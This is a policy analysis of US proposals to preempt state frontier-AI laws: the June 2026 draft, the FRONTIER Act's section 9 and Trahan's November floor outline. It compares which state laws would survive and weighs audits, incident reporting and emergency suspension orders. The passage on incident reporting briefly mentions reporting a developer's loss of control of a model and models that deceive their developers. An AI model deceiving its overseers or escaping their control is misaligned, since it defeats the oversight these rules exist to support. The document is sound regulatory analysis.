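These four fields are well known because states and Congress fought over them. Adding data breaches and junk faxes to the list would make federal law look less likely to weaken state protections. Every state requires companies to tell people about data breaches. The laws differ, and companies have asked for a single national rule for years, but Congress has not passed one. Ford notes that Congress banned most junk faxes in 1991 and let recipients sue for at least $500, a much stricter rule than the one it adopted for email twelve years later.

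Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions. The chemicals law had a capable regulator, divided advocates and an industry willing to accept new duties, so any of these could explain why it turned out better than CAN-SPAM. Whether a federal law counts as an improvement also depends on what it is compared with. CAN-SPAM was weaker than California's law, but it gave people in the 14 states without a spam law rights they had lacked.

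None of these fields had separate state laws for everyday harms and rare disasters. The email case shows that a strict state law can lead Congress to override milder ones on the same subject. The OCC's rule comes closest to a case in which a fight over one subject displaced state laws on another, but both subjects involved the same banks. Consumer and frontier AI laws often bind different companies, so Congress could easily override one kind and leave the other alone.

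## What does each side give up when a preemption bill separates the two kinds of law?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent the second half of 2026 trying to write a bill that would override state frontier laws and leave most consumer laws in force. They released a discussion draft in June and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a third version. Each version would override a different set of state laws.

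### Where Congress could draw the line

One option is to separate development from use. States could then regulate a bank that scores loan applicants with AI, but not the company that trained the model. However, many state laws apply to both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of laws that require documentation or risk assessments before the release of systems that employers will later use. A chatbot law that looks like a rule about use can also affect development if a company can comply only by training its model differently.

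Congress could instead separate catastrophic risk from other harms. A state could then make a developer publish its tests for racial bias but not its tests for help with biological weapons, even for the same model. This follows the difference between consumer and frontier laws more closely, but it works badly for duties that serve both purposes. For example, a duty to report the theft of a model's weights is the same whether the thief wants customers' data or a weapon.

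Whichever subject Congress chooses, it also has to decide whether its law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Some supporters of state AI laws would accept federal preemption if it were narrow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI proposes "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would displace only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. He calls this a "very reasonable compromise" in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) and predicts that most of the AI safety community would support or tolerate it.

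Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies also accepts narrow preemption, and his count of state laws is a good argument for keeping it narrow. Only about one in eight of the laws he counted had rules specific to developers or deployers, so a general freeze would remove about seven other laws for each one that did.

### The June draft

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) separated the development of AI from its use. For three years, no state could adopt, enforce or "continue in effect" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training goals, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for release. States could still enforce general laws, common-law remedies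 such as negligence suits, and rules on how companies offer or use AI products.

Reports disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* seems to count Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the draft would have left alone. But Roll Call quotes a document from Trahan's office that describes the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized." The document also lists two California consumer laws, AB 2013 on training data and SB 942 on labeling AI-generated content, as wholly or partly preempted.

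The draft's wording supports Trahan's office on the frontier laws. A frontier AI framework mostly describes how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it, which is almost exactly how the draft defined development. The phrase "continue in effect" means the draft also covers laws that states have already passed. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the draft as elevating leading state laws to nationwide standards, but section 121 would also have stopped the states from enforcing their own versions.

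It is less clear whether the draft would have preempted AB 2013, which makes developers post a summary of their training data when they offer a generative AI system to Californians. Training is part of development, but the law requires only a disclosure about it, and the draft protected state rules on "offering" AI products. California would have had a reasonable case for keeping the law, whatever the sponsors intended. Bullock notes that no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have had no precedent to follow. He expected them to find more than the three frontier laws preempted.

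The draft also treated anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the resulting model. A small company that adapts a model to read X-rays would therefore have been a developer, and a state rule about how it tested the model before selling it might have been preempted along with SB 53.

The audits and the preemption in the draft would both have expired after three years, so states would have regained their powers when the federal auditors lost theirs.

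### What section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan moved the line in July. Under section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risk, what its tests for that risk found, and other facts about a model that bear on it,
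- audits or verification of that work by outsiders,
- reports to any government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

AB 2013 would be safe under this version, because summaries of training data have little to do with mass casualties. SB 942's labeling rules would also be safe. The savings clauses would protect most other consumer laws, though the clause for general laws covers only laws that do not target AI developers. States could also decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

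The bill does not define "new," and whether SB 53 survives depends on that word. If it means "adopted after this act," then SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all stand. California could support this reading by pointing out that the sponsors dropped the phrase "continue in effect" from the June draft. But "new" could also mean "beyond what other law already requires," and then the frontier laws would be preempted, since nobody had to publish a safety framework before states required it. On a third reading, states would lose only the duties that go further than the federal ones, such as New York's shorter deadline.

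The sponsors had the existing laws in mind. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* for the July bill says the clause targets "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. A judge who gives little weight to such summaries could still rule for California. States should not count on that, and the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a date, as Congress did in the chemicals law.

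Section 9 of the July bill has no time limit, so it would bind states until Congress changed the law. At the December panel, according to Keith, Utah's Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." That limit was in the June draft, and his objection is stronger against the July bill.

### Gaps in both directions

The preemption in section 9 is less closely matched to the work the federal act takes over than the sponsors' summary suggests. The summary describes a match like Bullock's one-to-one idea.

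The bill preempts too much state law on incident reporting. Its own reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. It also defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, unless the company is solely a deployer. Suppose a state required the makers of diagnostic software to report injuries to patients. These companies would be developers, and an injury is a safety incident. Because the law would target AI, the exception for general laws would not apply. The state would lose its rule, and the federal act would not replace it. The same would happen to a state law on stolen weights from a small model that designs proteins, even though such a theft is also a catastrophic-risk problem.

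The disclosure and audit rules are less likely to have this effect because they refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. The sponsors could limit the incident clause the same way with a few words.

Section 9 also omits some of the stricter laws. It expressly bars states from requiring disclosure, audits and reports, but not from requiring safeguards or banning the release of dangerous models. A state could argue that it may forbid a release even though it may no longer require a safety report. The developer would answer that the ban obstructs a federal system in which the Commerce Secretary decides when a model is too dangerous, and might win. The June draft, by contrast, would clearly have invalidated such a ban.

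State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because an employee who reports a danger is not a developer making a disclosure. This matters because the sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no federal protection for whistleblowers. The June draft had one, but Bullock points out that it covered only employees who reported a violation of federal law, while SB 53 also covers employees who report dangers that aren't illegal.

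### Trahan's November floor

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's outline would set a federal floor that preempts weaker state laws. Without the full text, nobody yet knows who would decide which law is stronger, or whether a judge would compare whole statutes or single provisions.

The choice between comparing whole statutes and comparing single provisions would affect all three state laws. The July federal bill defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. California's SB 53 uses annual revenue above $500 million. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent $900 million on AI over three years would have to publish a framework under SB 53 but not under the federal bill. SB 53 is the stronger law for this company, but the federal bill is stronger for a research company with $60 million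 in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over the three years. A judge comparing whole statutes would have to decide which law is stronger overall.

If a federal law preempted a weaker state law, people in that state would lose little, because the federal duties would apply there too. The state might lose its agency's access to reports unless its attorney general signed up to receive the federal ones.

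### Which state laws would survive

The table shows how the three versions would treat several laws. Two of the laws are hypothetical: a duty on developers to test for bias before release, and a ban, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, on releasing dangerous models. The last column assumes Trahan keeps the rest of section 9 as it was in July.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November outline |
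|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: frameworks and incident reports | Overridden for three years | Probably overridden, depending on "new," with no end date | Stay where stronger than federal law |
| SB 53: whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably stay | Probably stay |
| AB 2013: training-data summaries | Overridden according to Trahan's office, but arguable | Stays | Stays |
| Colorado's SB 26-189: notice and recourse | Stays | Stays | Stays |
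| Bias-testing duty on developers | Overridden | Stays, without a savings clause | Stays, without a savings clause |
| Chatbot law for minors | Mostly stays, but rules on training are at risk | Stays | Stays |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Overridden | Not named, but open to challenge | Not named, but open to challenge |

In the June draft, consumer advocates gave up all or part of two California laws, along with any future rules on how developers train models. They got nearly all of this back in July. Defenders of SB 53 gained less from the July changes and lost the three-year limit.

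Of the consumer laws, the bias-testing duty is the most open to a preemption challenge under the July version. Discrimination is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so section 9 does not forbid the duty. But the clause protecting consumer and civil-rights laws applies only if a state puts no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release." A developer could argue that Congress meant to keep states out of those activities. The argument would probably fail, because a law can fall outside the exception without being banned. The state would still have to pay to defend the law, and Colorado's experience with xAI suggests it might agree to suspend enforcement during the case.

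### The case for the trade

The best argument for giving up state frontier laws is that the federal government could do the job better. Bullock argues that AI could become a serious national-security problem within ten years, or even two, and that the government would then need people who can regulate it. Only the federal government has enough staff, money and authority for this, and an agency cannot acquire such expertise in a few months. So Congress should start building the agency now, even if its first duties are modest.

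Bullock uses Illinois to show what states lack. Its audit law requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but no Illinois agency can write rules explaining what this means. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient with their clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the independent verification organizations that assess the largest developers, and could revoke the license of one that missed a serious weakness. Large developers would also need a yearly compliance audit. California has a similar problem with frameworks, since Bullock says xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare and general one. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for frameworks.

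The federal act would also set a standard for how safe a model must be, which SB 53 does not. Verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and estimates a 1% chance that it will contribute to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many safety advocates would find that alarming. But a model with the same risk and only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail. Under SB 53, a developer could release either model after describing its safeguards honestly.

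Safety advocates may gain most from incident reporting. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt. A California official placed the Hugging Face attack below SB 53's threshold, but it would probably meet the federal definition because it looks like a loss of control. The exception for tests designed to produce bad behavior applies only to models that deceive their developers.

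The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials stop a dangerous model, which no state frontier law does. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that concluded a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

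In return, the bill would protect developers by letting federal officials, including the president, restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which, according to Bullock, forced the company to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Under the bill, Anthropic could have had a hearing and then gone to court. An administration could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for its action.

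Most state attorneys general would gain a role, and those who already have one would keep it. Any of them could sign up to receive incident reports and verifiers' assessments, and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The attorney general of Ohio or Georgia, for example, could investigate a developer's broken promises under a frontier statute even if the state legislature had not passed one.

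### The case against it

The bill's text supports the objection by Americans for Responsible Innovation that states would lose their laws too early. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to write the rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If "new" covers existing laws, California could not enforce SB 53 during a year in which nothing replaced its main duties. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the first federal audits were complete.

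The federal system would also depend on one department. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and the emergency power belongs to the Secretary alone. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Bullock thinks Congress should create the powers anyway, so they exist when an administration wants to use them. A state that already has a working law may not want to wait for such an administration.

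Some of the safeguards could weaken over time. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, a growing share of those developers would fall outside the act, and only Congress could bring them back. States could have acted at that point under the June draft's three-year limit. Under section 9, states could not require incident reports from those developers, though they might still be able to require disclosures.

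The role for state attorneys general is smaller than it looks. If the US attorney general sued a developer first over a violation found by a verifier, a state could not sue that developer over the same violation. If the state had sued first, its case would stop and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general friendly to the developer could therefore bring a weak case, accept a small settlement in a form that bound everyone, and end the state's suit.

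People injured by a model would also lose some legal recourse, because licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits under federal and state law over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Bullock considers the threat of a lawsuit a weak check on auditors in Illinois. Under the preemption bill, the threat of losing a license would almost entirely replace it.

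The largest loss may be the laws that states would never write. Bullock reports that some of the June draft's transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. New York's legislature voted for reports of harmless near misses a year before the sponsors put them into a federal bill. If Congress had passed section 9 in 2024, it would have had few state examples to copy. Fiefia told the December panel that he will reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. Section 9 would block the bill's public safety plans and incident reports but not its child-protection plans.

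The state lawmakers who opposed the June draft also warned, in a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" even a limited clause in court. This could hurt consumer laws that the sponsors never meant to touch. A legislator may drop a proposed rule on hospital software when told that the state could spend two years defending it. The broad definition of "developer" in section 9 makes that threat more credible than a narrower one would.

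Bullock's argument for federal capacity does not require preemption, because Congress could create the Under Secretary, the audits and the emergency orders and leave state laws in force. Preemption is in the bill for political reasons. Obernolte backed the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Whether the trade is worth making depends on whether the federal half could pass without preemption.

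### After the 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act never came close to a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records that the House referred the bill to its commerce and science committees on July 23. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their authority. A dispute over which committee has jurisdiction over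 AI could delay a bill as much as a dispute over its contents.

The new majority makes a ceiling unlikely. Most Democrats have opposed broad preemption, and House leaders will decide which bills get a vote. Trahan switched from a ceiling to a floor about two weeks after the election, which suggests she saw less need to offer Republicans preemption, although her office had also faced months of criticism.

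A floor would also be hard to enact because Trump will still be president. In his March framework, he asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, and a floor would do nearly the opposite. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House to override a veto.

The industry has not yet had to choose between a federal floor and no federal law. Matt Schruers of CCIA told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim is a harmonized approach. A floor would not give companies that if California, New York and Illinois kept adding duties above it. It would set a common minimum in the other 47 states, but most of those states now impose no comparable duties. A floor would therefore mainly mean more regulation for a frontier developer, whose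 best reason to accept one is the limit on sudden federal action of the kind Anthropic faced in June.

Alan Butler of EPIC suggested a compromise on the same panel. Congress would match the strongest state protections, and courts would settle any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law. If the federal act were strong enough, states would have little reason to exceed it, and companies would get something close to one standard without an express ban on state laws. Keeping the act strong as models changed would be harder. States could still act if Congress fell behind, but Schruers's members are asking Congress to remove that freedom.
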